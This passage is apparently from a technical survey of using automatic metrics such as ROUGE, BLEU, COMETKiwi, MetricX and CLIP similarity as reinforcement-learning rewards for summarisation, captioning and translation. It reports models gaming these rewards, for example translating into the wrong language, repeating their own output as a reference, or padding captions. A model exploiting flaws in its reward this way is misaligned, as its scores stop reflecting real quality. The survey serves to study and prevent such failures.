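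Its design helps explain why. One network selects sentences from the article and another rewrites them. Only the selector is trained on ROUGE, while the rewriter is trained by maximum likelihood, so the reward can do little damage to grammar. The human evaluation also compared two different architectures, so it does not isolate the effect of the reward.

Böhm and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by training the same selector once on ROUGE and once on a reward fitted to human ratings. The fitted reward had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with those ratings. Three people rated the summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The average was 1.75 with the ROUGE reward and 2.20 with the fitted reward, although the fitted reward gave lower ROUGE scores. The raters preferred the fitted version for 75% of the articles and the ROUGE version for 15%. Six summaries contained redundant sentences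 under the ROUGE reward, compared with two under the fitted reward. Because the selector had little control over grammar, the ROUGE reward mainly harmed the choice of content.

The same work also compared systems that only extract sentences. Human raters gave the extract-only version of Chen and Bansal's system an average of 1.66, and gave Refresh, another system with a ROUGE-based reward, 2.27. Refresh had lower ROUGE scores and shorter summaries, at 83 tokens against 95. Böhm and colleagues think length explains the mismatch, because longer summaries tend to get higher ROUGE scores in this range. The gap between the two systems also shows that a ROUGE reward can lead to quite different results depending on the rest of the system.

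Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, kept likelihood training alongside the reward to protect readability. Rewarding ROUGE-L improved ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and METEOR, an overlap metric that also accepts synonyms. Their human test was favourable, but the model tested was also rewarded for importance and logical consistency, so the result cannot be attributed to ROUGE alone.

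### Selecting by ROUGE without training

These experiments leave open how much of the damage came from ROUGE and how much from the training algorithm, since policy gradients can distort a model even when the reward carries no information. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) removed the training algorithm from the comparison by using best-of-n. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per input from a 1.3-billion-parameter model and kept the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models trained on human preferences.

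Human judges rated the text selected with ROUGE clearly worse than the text selected with the reward models. With ROUGE, quality also started to decline much sooner as $n$ grew. Every candidate came from the same unmodified model, so the decline must come from the kind of text that scores well on ROUGE.

Stiennon and colleagues also compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, using their reward models. At the same average reward, people found the two about equally good, even though reinforcement learning had moved the model further from the base model in KL divergence. If this also holds for ROUGE, how high a score a developer aims for matters more than the method used to reach it.

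### Captioning: broken endings and missing grammar

Image captioning models trained to maximise the n-gram metric CIDEr produced captions that broke off before the end. *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (2018) calls these "bad endings". They occurred even though captions are short and each picture usually has several references, which gives n-gram metrics more to match.

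An n-gram metric can favour them. Suppose the reference is "a man rides a horse on a beach" and the model is unsure about the setting.

| Output | BLEU |
|---|---|
| a man rides a horse | 0.55 |
| a man rides a horse on a | 0.87 |
| a man rides a horse on a field | 0.84 |

The broken caption scores higher than the shorter complete one because "on a" adds matches and reduces the brevity penalty. It also scores higher than the caption with the wrong noun, which adds n-grams that match nothing. A caption with the correct noun would score 1.00, so under BLEU breaking off gives a higher expected score only when the model's best guess at the noun has less than about a 16% chance of being right. CIDEr also rewards fragments, but its threshold would be different because it weights n-grams by rarity.

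The remedy in the 2018 work was to restrict the model's choice of next word using n-gram statistics from ordinary language. Training converged faster, and results improved once the bad endings were gone. Using a neural language model to restrict the choice worked even better. The remedy came from outside the metric, as did the likelihood training that fixed the summaries of Paulus and colleagues.

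SPICE parses captions into objects, attributes and relations and compares those, so a reward based on SPICE alone gives little direct incentive to write a grammatical sentence. *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) combines SPICE with CIDEr, which responds to wording and word order. The paper also optimised captioning models for various existing metrics and found that those metrics correlated poorly with human judgement. Human raters preferred the captions from models trained on the combination.

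Evidence from video captioning is more favourable. In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017), CIDEr was the metric reward that most improved both automatic scores and human ratings. But a caption can match most of the reference's n-grams and still contradict it. The researchers therefore added a classifier that estimates whether the reference logically implies the caption, and subtracted a fixed penalty from CIDEr whenever that estimate fell below a threshold. The penalty targets errors like the false Tuesday sentence, which barely lower an n-gram overlap score.

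### Dialogue summaries that improved on both counts

By 2023, researchers could start from pretrained models that already wrote fluently. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Semi-Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Text Generation*, used several such models, with up to 737 million parameters, and aimed to make training faster. Ordinary reinforcement learning generates each sample token by token. Their method takes a text that the model wrote earlier, masks about 40% of its tokens and fills all the gaps at once, in up to 64 different ways. The likelihood term stays in the objective throughout.

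Three workers gave scores of −1, 0 or 1 to summaries of 50 conversations from SAMSum, a dataset of chats with short summaries. Some of the summaries came from a model trained with ordinary, token-by-token reinforcement learning.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 53.09 | 49.02 | 0.564 | 0.52 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 54.10 | 49.58 | 0.575 | 0.57 |
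| Semi-offline method | 54.27 | 50.57 | 0.576 | 0.63 |

All the scores rose, including BERTScore and the human rating, which were not part of the reward. The human rating rose by only 0.11, which, with 150 ratings per model, is equivalent to about 16 ratings moving up one step. Chen and colleagues report no significance test for this difference.

They also trained a model to write questions about passages of text, with BLEU and ROUGE as the reward. BLEU rose from 27.43 to 27.79, and human ratings hardly changed. On a three-point scale, grammar stayed at 2.91 and correctness at 2.71, while understandability went from 2.95 to 2.97. The base model was already near the top of the scale, so it had little room to improve. The largest increase in ROUGE was on CNN/Daily Mail, where ROUGE-L went from 41.86 to 45.35. This case most resembles the failures of 2017 and 2019, but the human ratings cover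 only the other two tasks.

### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

The strongest evidence in favour of an n-gram reward comes from Chang and colleagues' BLEUBERI. Before training anything, they measured how often BLEU agrees with people, using about 900 pairs of chatbot responses for which a user had already chosen the better one. With five references per prompt, collected from other language models, BLEU scored the user's choice higher 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Always choosing the longer response, a more useful baseline than chance, matched the user's choice 65.1% of the time.

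Agreement depended heavily on the choice of reference. With a single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, it was above 72%. With one from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, it fell to 60.9%, lower than the agreement from always choosing the longer response. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references gave 69.5%. Those references were about 4.5 times as long as the responses, and agreement generally fell as the difference in length grew. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where two correct answers can look quite different.

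The researchers then trained three models with GRPO for 1,250 steps. As a control, they ran GRPO on the two Qwen models with a random number between 0 and 1 as the reward. They also trained models by likelihood on the same references, first for a single pass through the data and then for as many steps as GRPO. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, as judged by the language model GPT-4.1 mini.

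| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Likelihood, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Likelihood, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward improved the larger Qwen model by 10.3 points, while the random reward improved it by only 1.0, so almost all of the improvement depended on the information in BLEU. The random reward made the smaller Qwen model worse. BLEU did nearly as well as the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly better on Llama, which had first been through a round of likelihood training.

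The last row shows that likelihood training on the references, given the same number of steps, did about as well as BLEU on Llama and better on both Qwen models. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from having good references, and BLEU is one way of using them. Chang and colleagues caution that no comparison between the two methods is entirely fair, because they work so differently.

Two of the paper's co-authors compared 120 pairs of responses from the larger Qwen model, one trained on BLEU and the other on the reward model. They had not seen any outputs before and did not know which model wrote which response. One judged the BLEU-trained response better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Where both had a clear preference, they agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The result supports rough parity between the two rewards.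 The human evaluation did not include the base model, so the evidence of improvement over it comes from the automated judge.

BLEU training did not make the responses less accurate. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with VeriScore, a program that extracts factual claims from a response and checks them against web search results. On questions about history, the BLEU-trained model scored 54.2, against 50.5 for the reward-model version and 51.4 for likelihood training. It also scored highest on a set of long factual answers and was level with the reward-model version on questions about current facts. It still made plain errors. For example, its answer to a question about the world's oldest living person included the claim that the woman it named was still alive in October 2023, which the search results did not support.

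After BLEU training, 27.1% of the larger Qwen model's responses and 51.6% of the smaller one's began with "Certainly!". The base models rarely wrote this, and it occurs in under 1% of the references, so copying the references cannot explain it. After training with the reward model, the most common opening was "Sure!", in 35.2% and 70.6% of responses respectively. Chang and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplifies tendencies already latent in the Qwen models, and the Llama models did not start using these openings. Another possible explanation is that responses with such an opening tended to be complete and on topic, so the opening spread along with the features that BLEU rewarded. The researchers removed these openings before the human evaluation, so the annotators did not judge them.

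Response length and formatting also varied with the training method. For the larger Qwen model, responses averaged 686 tokens after BLEU training, 554 after training on the reward model and 947 after one pass of likelihood training. Formatting such as headings and bold type appeared in 71% of responses after BLEU training, 91% after reward-model training and 48% after likelihood training. Without the same figures for the base model, it is unclear how much BLEU training changed the style.

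### Why the results differ

The effect of training on a metric depends partly on how likely each output was under the base model. Under the exponential formula, with scores between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 10$, training can multiply the odds of one output against another by at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Incoherent text with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base model would remain rare, while text with a one-in-a-hundred chance could become dominant if it scored well. Training on ROUGE could therefore promote incoherent text in a 2017 summariser that often produced it. A large pretrained model produces much less incoherent text, so there is less for training to promote. This protection weakens as optimisation gets stronger, and it preserves fluency better than truth, because fluent false sentences are common in the output of any model.

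How well n-gram overlap works as a reward also depends on the errors that need correcting. When asked for headlines about renewable energy, the base Qwen2.5-7B model wrote about tables of fruit, with program code and a fragment of Korean. Even crude word matching can distinguish that from a real answer. Google's translator and the news summarisers already wrote on the right subject, so their remaining errors were often too subtle for n-gram overlap to detect.

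Chang and colleagues' comparison of training data suggests the same. Training on the 1,000 prompts where the base model's BLEU was lowest raised the benchmark average to 45.3. Training on the 1,000 where it was highest gave an average of 33.4, slightly below the base model's.

Better references also explain part of the gap, though having more of them did not help in training. On those 1,000 hard prompts, training with one reference from the original dataset gave a score of 45.3, compared with 44.2 for five references from mixed sources. References from Gemini gave 34.6, almost no gain over the base model. They averaged about 670 tokens, but training capped responses at 512, so the model could not have matched their length. A CNN/Daily Mail summariser had only one list of highlights to match, so a good summary that chose different facts would have scored badly.

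The strength of optimisation is more difficult to compare across the studies. Stiennon and colleagues varied it directly in a best-of-n experiment and found that quality eventually fell as they optimised harder for ROUGE. Chang and colleagues stopped after one pass through 5,000 prompts, so their results do not rule out a later decline. A developer who trains for ten times as long cannot assume that the benchmark gains will hold.

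Some of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Böhm and colleagues found a correlation of 0.3 for ROUGE, which is on a different scale from BLEU's 74% agreement with chatbot users. If scores and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.3 means that the metric puts about 60% of pairs in the same order as the ratings. That still leaves a gap of about 14 points, but the chatbot comparison was also easier, since it left out ties and often set a strong model against a weak one. Chatbot responses also tend to be longer than news summaries, so an n-gram metric has more words to average over.

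The human evaluations also measured different things. Scialom and colleagues had raters score readability separately from relevance, and readability collapsed while relevance declined only mildly. An overall rating, or a comparison with another optimised model, could miss a smaller loss of this kind. The human evidence that optimisation improves on the base model comes mainly from 50 chat summaries and some captioning studies. The much larger gains in instruction following were judged by a language model.

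## What happens when the reward is an embedding or learned metric

An n-gram reward trains a generator to use the reference's words. Embedding metrics and learned metrics also give credit for other wordings, which addresses the main complaint about BLEU and ROUGE. But matching the reference's words also keeps the output in the right language and at roughly the right length. Without that constraint, the output may be in the wrong language or be much too long or too short.

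### One translator, three rewards

The cleanest comparison is by Feng and colleagues, who trained the same base model with the same algorithm, using BLEU, COMETKiwi or the sum of the two as the reward. They used 6,565 training sentences for each direction between English and Chinese. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on English-to-Chinese translation.

| Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
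|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| BLEU + COMETKiwi | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on either metric alone raised that metric by about nine points. Training on BLEU hardly changed COMETKiwi, but training on COMETKiwi lowered BLEU by eight points. In Chinese-to-English translation, training on BLEU also lowered COMETKiwi, from 68.27 to 65.35.

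Training on the sum of BLEU and COMETKiwi achieved 70% of the COMETKiwi gain without losing any BLEU. Compared with the sum, training on COMETKiwi alone raised COMETKiwi by another 2.6 points but lowered BLEU by 17.9 points. The sum also gave slightly higher BLEU than training on BLEU alone, for both model sizes and both translation directions. This may be because COMETKiwi distinguishes between outputs with nearly equal BLEU, so the algorithm can learn more from each group of samples.

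Training on the COMETKiwi reward can also raise BLEU, as it did for the 3-billion-parameter base model, from only 15.90 to 24.32. Almost any improvement to a poor translation brings it closer to the reference, whereas a decent translation can be reworded without getting better or worse.

Feng and colleagues describe the resulting styles from sample translations. Training on BLEU produced literal translations built from phrases likely to be in the reference, sometimes at the expense of nuance. Training on COMETKiwi produced translations that kept the meaning but used different words from the reference, and training on the sum of the two metrics produced something in between. They did not measure how literal the translations were, but the difference in scores also appeared in language pairs outside the training data. From German to Chinese, the BLEU-trained model scored higher on BLEU (37.00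 against 22.83), while the COMETKiwi-trained model scored higher on XCOMET (87.66 against 83.86).

Feng and colleagues did not ask people to rate the freer translations, so we don't know whether they are better. XCOMET belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi and was trained on similar human ratings, so it may share COMETKiwi's mistakes. The COMETKiwi-trained model outscored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a strong commercial model, on both metrics, but its BLEU score was 15.6 points lower. A small model may have become that good at one task, but overfitting to the metric would produce the same pattern.

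The training also changed the reasoning section that the models wrote before each translation, although no part of the reward measured that section. It gradually switched from English to the language of the translation, even for language pairs that the model had not trained on. Some Llama and Tower models filled the section with placeholder text. These changes look harmless, because models trained without the reasoning section translated about as well.

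*SSR-Zero* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two rewards for training a translation model, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and the same source sentences for both. One reward was COMETKiwi, and the other was the model's own rating of its translations from 0 to 100. On all six test sets, the COMETKiwi-trained model scored 0.6 to 2.0 points higher than the self-rated model on a larger version of COMETKiwi, but up to 0.5 points lower on XCOMET. Its lead was therefore specific to COMETKiwi. Both models scored far above the base model on both metrics, though part of that gap arose because the base model had not been taught to follow instructions. For translation into Chinese, adding one example to the base model's prompt raised its average XCOMET score from 79.1 to 84.4, and the model trained on its own ratings reached 90.0.

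Two bilingual annotators then rated 200 translations in each direction. The self-scoring model averaged 85.65 into Chinese and 91.05 into English, compared with 82.90 and 89.69 for the standard instruction-tuned version of the same base model. These gains are small, about 0.15 and 0.10 standard deviations. The annotators did not rate translations from the COMETKiwi-trained model.

### Bad translations with good scores

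Quality estimation is most useful for languages with few translations, but it can fail badly on them. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, wanted to improve translation among about 100 languages using only untranslated text. They used MetricX-24, an earlier version of MetricX-25, as the reward, without reference translations. Its scores run from −25 to 0 on the MQM scale, where a minor error takes off one point and a major error five.

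In one of the paper's examples, the model had to translate an English sentence about the shared goal of two American sports bodies into Chinese. The table shows four faulty outputs and their scores. XCOMET runs from 0 to 100, so the minus sign before 99.19 in the paper must be a typo.

| Failure | Output | MetricX | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-generated reference | the Chinese translation twice, with a label in between | −2.91 | 89.97 |
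| Wrong language | a Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| Non-translation | an English paraphrase | −3.08 | 99.19 |
| Over-translation | a Chinese translation with an invented clause | −2.05 | 81.06 |

On MetricX's scale, each output has the equivalent of two or three minor errors. The English paraphrase has the highest XCOMET score of the four, although it is no use to a Chinese reader. Other examples are more extreme. For a French sentence that was meant to be translated into German, a French paraphrase scored −0.37 and an Italian translation −0.35, both close to perfect. In another source sentence, the founder of the company Ring could not hear his doorbell from his garage workshop. In a Chinese output, the company instead first used doorbells to attract customers. That output scored −3.70, a smaller deduction than for a single major error. Liu and colleagues also list under-translation,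 in which the output leaves out part of the source.

The wrong-language failure occurs because MetricX receives the source and the output but not the requested language. A good Korean translation conveys the English sentence even if the user asked for Chinese, and an English paraphrase conveys it even more closely. BLEU would score either output near zero because a Chinese reference shares almost no words with Korean or English text.

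A generator can supply its own reference because MetricX and XCOMET can work with or without one and take all the texts as one joined input. When an output contains the same translation twice, the second copy can act as the reference, and it matches the first. In preliminary runs, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct learned to do this in every case, but the larger models did not. Metrics that require a real reference can also be exploited. Training against BLEURT can produce "universal translations", which score well whatever the source.

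Training made the wrong-language failure dominant. LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual translation model, wrote in the wrong language 7.67% of the time before training and 92.43% of the time after training on MetricX alone. That is a 147-fold increase in the odds. Liu and colleagues used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$, which corresponds to $\lambda = 100$ in the exponential formula. If all wrong-language outputs scored the same amount $\Delta$ above the others, the required advantage would be

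$$\Delta = \frac{\ln 147}{100} \approx 0.05$$

The calculation gives a figure, in MetricX points, equal to a twentieth of a minor error. The true figure will differ because GRPO rescales rewards within each group and training stops before reaching the optimum. Still, the calculation shows that a slight but consistent preference for bad outputs is enough when the KL penalty is weak.

### Adding back what the metric leaves out

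Liu and colleagues fixed the reward by adding two programs and called the resulting method WALAR. One is a language identifier, which checks whether the output is in the requested language. If it is not, the reward is −25, the lowest possible MetricX score.

The other program estimates whether the output covers the whole source and nothing else. It represents the words of both texts as vectors and links pairs that are similar in context. If it finds a set $A$ of linked pairs between a source of $m$ words and an output of $n$ words, precision is $|A|/n$ and recall is $|A|/m$. Their combination, and the full reward, are

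$$F_1 = \frac{2|A|}{m+n}, \qquad r = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ \text{MetricX} + 20\,F_1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a ten-word source has a ten-word translation in which every word has one partner, so $F_1$ is 1. Adding five invented words with no partners lowers $F_1$ to 20/25, or 0.8, and the reward falls by four points, nearly as much as for a major error. Leaving words out also lowers $F_1$, by reducing recall.

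The alignment term can favour outputs that mix two languages, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. The language identifier often missed such mixtures. The researchers therefore added a tool that finds the foreign segments and masks them before the other programs compute their scores.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX with different versions of the reward to see what each part of it contributed. In the table, spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces, using one tokenizer for all languages, and wrong-language outputs receive the minimum XCOMET score. Both columns cover translation from a small set of representative languages, including English, Arabic and Swahili. The references averaged 62.0 tokens.

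| Reward | Wrong language | Tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX + language | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX + language + alignment | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The language check removed the most obvious failure but left a subtler one. XCOMET was five points above the base model, while spBLEU was more than three points below it. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower spBLEU to over-translation. Length alone cannot explain it, because the base model's outputs were even longer, so the added material or the wording must also have changed. With the alignment term, the average length was close to the references' and spBLEU rose above the base model's. XCOMET fell by 0.6 points, so a developer who relied on it would have picked the version without the alignment term.

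Changing the weight on the alignment term can also move the metrics in different directions. On validation data, raising the weight from 0 to 20 increased spBLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 but worsened the MetricX score from −4.38 to −5.27. At a weight of 25, all the metrics were worse than at 20. The researchers chose 20 because it gave the best spBLEU, reasoning that training towards one neural metric could inflate others. A weight of 5 gave 80% of the spBLEU gain and the highest XCOMET score, so the choice depends on which metric deserves more trust.

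Native speakers also tended to prefer translations from LLaMAX trained with the complete reward over those from the base model. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the trained model's translation in 42% of cases and the base model's in 24%, and judged 34% equal. From English to Kannada, the figures were 51%, 10% and 39%. Averaged over 1,414 language directions, LLaMAX's spBLEU rose from 17.27 to 19.49, and its score from the language model Gemini 3 Flash rose from 57.25 to 67.03. The gain was smaller for Qwen3-8B, whose spBLEU rose from 13.75 to 14.25.

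Much of this gain came from using the reward to select good translations, regardless of the training method. In a variant without reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest repaired reward, and trained LLaMAX to imitate it. This achieved 70% of the spBLEU gain but only 36% of the XCOMET gain.

*SSR-Zero* addressed many of the same problems with a few lines of instructions. Yang and colleagues told the model, when it scored its own translations, to give zero to any output that was in the wrong language, included irrelevant content or offered several translations. A language model can apply such rules directly if it can reliably spot violations, whereas a fixed metric needs a separate program for each rule.

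### Sentence embeddings for Tibetan

An embedding reward can also compare the output with a reference as a whole. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used such a reward to improve Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on Tibetan. Unlike BERTScore, which matches individual tokens, their encoder turns each text into a single vector. The reward depends on the cosine similarity $s$ between the output's vector and the reference's:

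$$R_{\text{sim}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \le \tau \\ \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau} & \text{if } s > \tau \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is roughly the similarity the model reaches after brief likelihood training on 5,000 examples. The encoder learned from Chinese–Tibetan sentence pairs to give translations similar vectors, so it cannot be relied on to distinguish the two languages. The full reward therefore includes a simple check that the output does not mix scripts.

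Reinforcement learning on about 90,000 further examples of Tibetan–Chinese translation raised the similarity from 0.559 to 0.716 and BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.395 to 0.452. BLEU fell in the COMETKiwi experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model, but the reward here still compares outputs with a reference, which limits how far the wording can stray from it.

Likelihood training on the same data did much better on both measures, with a similarity of 0.828 and a BLEU of 0.601. GPT-5.2 judged the translations from likelihood training better 59.2% of the time and those from reinforcement learning better 33.5% of the time. But the model forgot less after reinforcement learning, scoring 65.8 on a Chinese reading comprehension test, against 63.0 after likelihood training.

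Leaving out the script check made the output much worse, although Zhang and colleagues tested this only with a reward that also included BLEU. With BLEU, embedding similarity and the script check, the final similarity was 0.618. Without the check, it was 0.231, below the 0.559 measured before reinforcement learning, and the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese.

This differs from the MetricX result. A generator exploiting the embedding would score high on similarity, but this one scored low. Training seems to have broken down, possibly in part because of the threshold. Once every sampled output falls below $\tau$, they all get a similarity reward of zero, so that part of the reward no longer favours the better ones. A developer watching the target metric would at least have noticed the collapse.

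### Headlines with fewer matching words

Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of reward to train a model to write headlines for Tibetan news articles. They again compared reinforcement learning with likelihood training on all the data.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Similarity | Preferred by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.310 | 0.650 | 35.1% |
| Embedding reward | 0.253 | 0.640 | 51.2% |

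GPT-5.2 compared the two headlines using the article but no reference. It preferred the headlines from the embedding reward, even though they shared fewer words with the references and were no closer to them in meaning, as measured by the encoder. This suggests that their ROUGE-L is lower because they use different words, not because they are worse. The evidence is limited because the study had no human raters, and a language model may judge Tibetan headlines less reliably than English ones.

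### Captions that name everything and say it badly

A metric for image captions can compare the text directly with the picture. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained on image-text pairs from the web to give a picture and its description similar vectors. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho et al., 2022) used the cosine similarity of the two vectors as a reward, which made reference captions unnecessary. Cho and colleagues hoped this would produce more specific captions, because reference captions tend to mention only the most prominent objects.

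| Reward | BLEU | CIDEr | BERTScore | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 32.5 | 110.3 | 0.937 | 0.758 |
| CIDEr | 38.2 | 124.9 | 0.942 | 0.759 |
| CLIP | 6.2 | 11.2 | 0.882 | 0.860 |
| CIDEr + CLIP | 37.7 | 124.6 | 0.941 | 0.772 |
| CLIP + grammar | 16.9 | 71.0 | 0.924 | 0.793 |

Training with CLIP as the reward made captions more detailed but less grammatical. For a view through an airport window, the CIDEr-trained model wrote "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The CLIP-trained model mentioned rows of parked planes and fog, but ended with "terminal window motion position area motionn". On a set of images with detailed human descriptions, its captions included 20.8% of the words that annotators had used for the background, compared with 13.1% for CIDEr training.

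This happens because CLIP was trained to match pictures with their descriptions, a task that depends mostly on which things the text mentions and rarely on word order or grammar. Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues (2024), in *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model*, measured one consequence by counting repeated words. Captions averaged 1.4 repeats when the captioner was trained on CIDEr, 11.8 with CLIP similarity, and 5.5 with PAC-Score, a version of CLIP retrained on cleaner captions. PAC-Score agrees better with human ratings than CLIP similarity does, but using it only about halved the repetition.

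Adding CLIP similarity to CIDEr kept the n-gram scores high but brought little of the CLIP gain. This result probably differs from that for the sum of BLEU and COMETKiwi because of scale. CIDEr varies much more from caption to caption than CLIP similarity does, so it dominates an unweighted sum.

The two more successful remedies changed the metric itself. Cho and colleagues damaged reference captions by repeating, removing, inserting and reordering words, and trained CLIP's text network to tell the damaged captions from the originals. They then included the estimated probability that a caption is grammatical in the reward. Moratelli and colleagues instead collected real failures from models already trained on CLIP similarity or PAC-Score, and trained CLIP to score these captions as mismatches for their pictures. Training on the corrected metric reduced repeated words to 2.7 per caption, still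 about twice as many as training on CIDEr.

In a comparison on 50 images, annotators preferred captions from the grammar-corrected reward 51.0% of the time and CIDEr-trained captions 30.8% of the time. The questions covered overall quality, background, objects, attributes and relations, but none measured fluency separately. The annotators also did not see captions from the uncorrected CLIP reward, so the evidence of its damage comes from examples and automatic scores.

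### What each reward leaves free

The rewards differ less in how much freedom they leave than in where they leave it.

| Reward | Properties it mostly holds in place | Properties it leaves free | Damage that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram overlap | language, rough length, many of the reference's words | small words that change the facts, grammar between matches | incoherent summaries, captions that break off |
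| Quality estimation | most of the source's meaning, fluency | which language, added content, choice of words | wrong language, invented clauses |
| Sentence embedding with a reference | overall meaning | choice of words, mixing of languages | mixed Tibetan and Chinese |
| CLIP similarity | objects and details in the picture | grammar, word order, repetition | long, repetitive captions |

How easily a person can notice the damage depends on which property the metric left unconstrained. Anyone who reads English can see that a ROUGE-trained summary has become incoherent or that a CLIP-trained caption ends in a string of nouns. Output in the wrong language is just as obvious, and a language identifier can count it automatically, but the MetricX score did not reflect it. Over-translation is the hardest to catch. The Chinese sentence about Ring's doorbells reads like an ordinary statement about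 a company, and only someone who compares it with the English source will find that it is false. Learned metrics are therefore not simply safer than n-gram metrics, because they tend to preserve fluency, which makes the remaining errors more convincing.

A drop in an n-gram score can flag such cases but cannot diagnose them. BLEU or spBLEU dropped when LLaMAX wrote in the wrong language, when it added content, and when CLIP-trained captions lost their grammar. But BLEU also dropped by eight points in Feng and colleagues' COMETKiwi experiment, where nobody has shown that the translations got worse, and ROUGE-L was lower for the Tibetan headlines that GPT-5.2 preferred. BERTScore gives a fainter signal. When the captioning reward changed from CIDEr to CLIP, BLEU fell from 38.2 to 6.2, while BERTScore fell only from 0.942 to 0.882, which is easy to overlook if you don't know how narrow BERTScore's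 usual range is.

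## Testing the metric before training on it

Most of the failures described so far became apparent only after a model had learned them. A developer can find many of them earlier, and with far less effort, by using the metric to score texts with known faults. A metric's published agreement with human raters can't replace this test, because it covers only the outputs of ordinary systems. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) likewise argues that a metric should both correlate with human ratings and withstand edits meant to exploit it.

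### Editing good outputs

The developer first collects a few hundred inputs with a good output for each. The outputs are then edited one way at a time, so that any change in the score has a single cause. Useful edits include swapping a number or a name, negating a clause, cutting off the ending, repeating a sentence, replacing the output with a copy of the source, and answering in the wrong language. At least one edit should be harmless, such as moving a clause, to give a baseline for judging how far the score falls after the others.

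The table lists the damage from each edit next to the change in score. The MQM scale works well for this, with one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The example below gives a useless output 25 points, the worst score on MetricX's scale. The starting text is the reference itself, "the committee postponed the vote on Monday", so both scores start at 1.00.

| Edit | Damage | Fall in BLEU | Fall in ROUGE-L |
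|---|---|---|---|
| "on Monday" moved to the front | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| "delayed" for "postponed" | 0 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| whole sentence repeated | 1 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| "on Monday" cut | 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| "never" inserted before "postponed" | 5 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| "Tuesday" for "Monday" | 5 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| answer in German | 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a metric were safe to train on, its score would fall more for edits further down the table. Here only the German answer ranks where it should. Under BLEU, each of the three major errors lowers the score less than a harmless synonym does. Under ROUGE-L, the "never" that reverses the meaning lowers the score least of all the edits.

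In a real test, each row would show an average over many edited outputs. The starting texts should not be the references, because an n-gram score that starts at its maximum can only fall. It is also worth recording the share of damaged outputs that score at least as high as the original, and the share that score above a harmless variant of the same output. The second figure matters more for training with GRPO, which compares outputs for the same input.

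Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020), in *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, made such edits to captions from the COCO dataset, which has five human captions per picture. They treated one caption as a system's output, scored it against the other four, and then replaced selected words with a placeholder.

| Words replaced | Share of all words | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
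| none | – | 19.95 | 0.551 |
| "people" | 0.61% | 19.53 | 0.547 |
| "a" | 16.7% | 9.20 | 0.480 |
| random content words | 16.7% | 13.63 | 0.413 |

Removing "a" from a caption lowers BLEU more than removing the same number of content words, even though the caption is still easy to understand. BERTScore correctly falls more when the content words are removed. Changing every "woman" to "man", which affected one word in 185, lowered BLEU by only about 0.3 and BERTScore by only 0.002. These drops were small partly because the scores were averaged over all the captions, most of which were unchanged. A developer should therefore average over the edited outputs only.

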